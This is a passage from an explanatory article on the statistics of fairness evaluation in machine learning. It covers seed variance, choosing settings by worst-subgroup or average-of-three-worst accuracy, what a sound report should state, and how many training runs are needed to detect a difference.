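Training noise is different in this respect, because different seeds produce different classifiers. A developer who trains ten models, finds one that serves the worst subgroup well and confirms this on new data has a better classifier to use. But the best of ten runs is poor evidence about the method, and it overstates performance most for methods whose results vary most between runs. If the adversary's parity gaps on Adult followed a bell-shaped distribution, the smallest of ten would average about 5 points, and a paper that showed only that run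 would make the method look very successful. Begley and colleagues' accuracy figures have a related weakness, since they are the highest that any run achieved on the test data within each fairness limit.

Worst-group accuracy becomes less useful for choosing settings as the number of subgroups grows. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stylized Meta-Album*, using images they had redrawn in different visual styles. They used up to 144 subgroups (12 classes in 12 styles) and trained on data in which each class appeared mostly in one style. With so many subgroups, at least one often had near-zero accuracy under every setting, so worst-group accuracy gave the automated search almost no information about which settings were better.

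They propose choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst subgroups. Suppose that each subgroup has 20 validation cases, and that two candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 65% | 61.7% |
| B | 55% | 70% | 75% | 66.7% |

A has the higher worst-group accuracy, but by only one case out of the 20 in the worst subgroup. B has the higher average, with two more cases correct in each of the other two positions.

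Mussard and colleagues tested the rule on images of textures, with 50 runs per configuration and downsampling to balance the subgroups. With 16 or more subgroups, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst subgroups gave higher worst-subgroup accuracy on the test data than choosing by worst-subgroup accuracy. With 64 subgroups, even choosing by overall accuracy did slightly better than choosing by worst-subgroup accuracy. The rule is only for choosing settings. The final test should still report the worst subgroup's own error, because the average can hide one subgroup with very poor results. With only four subgroups, the average excludes only the best one, so it doesn't focus much on the worst.

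### What a sound report states

A reader can judge a claimed improvement in worst-subgroup error only if the report contains:

- the number of test cases in each subgroup, split by true label if the fairness measure depends on it, and an interval for the worst subgroup's error;
- the results of several training runs for every method, including ordinary training, with each subgroup's error as well as the gap;
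- what changed between runs, such as the starting weights, the data order or the split of the data;
- whether "±" means the standard deviation between runs or the standard error of their average, which for five runs is less than half as large;
- how many settings and seeds the developers tried for each method, and which score on which data decided the winner;
- a final test on data that played no part in that choice.

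The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect. If single runs of two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their results must differ by about $2.77\sigma$ before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. In the speech study, Ginjala and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.30 for the ethnicity gap, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates divided by the overall rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, a developer needs about

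$$k\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an improvement of 4 points takes about four runs of each method, and detecting one of 2 points takes about sixteen. This calculation covers training noise only. If the worst subgroup has 30 test cases, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 8.4 points, and the developers need more test cases before further runs can settle anything.
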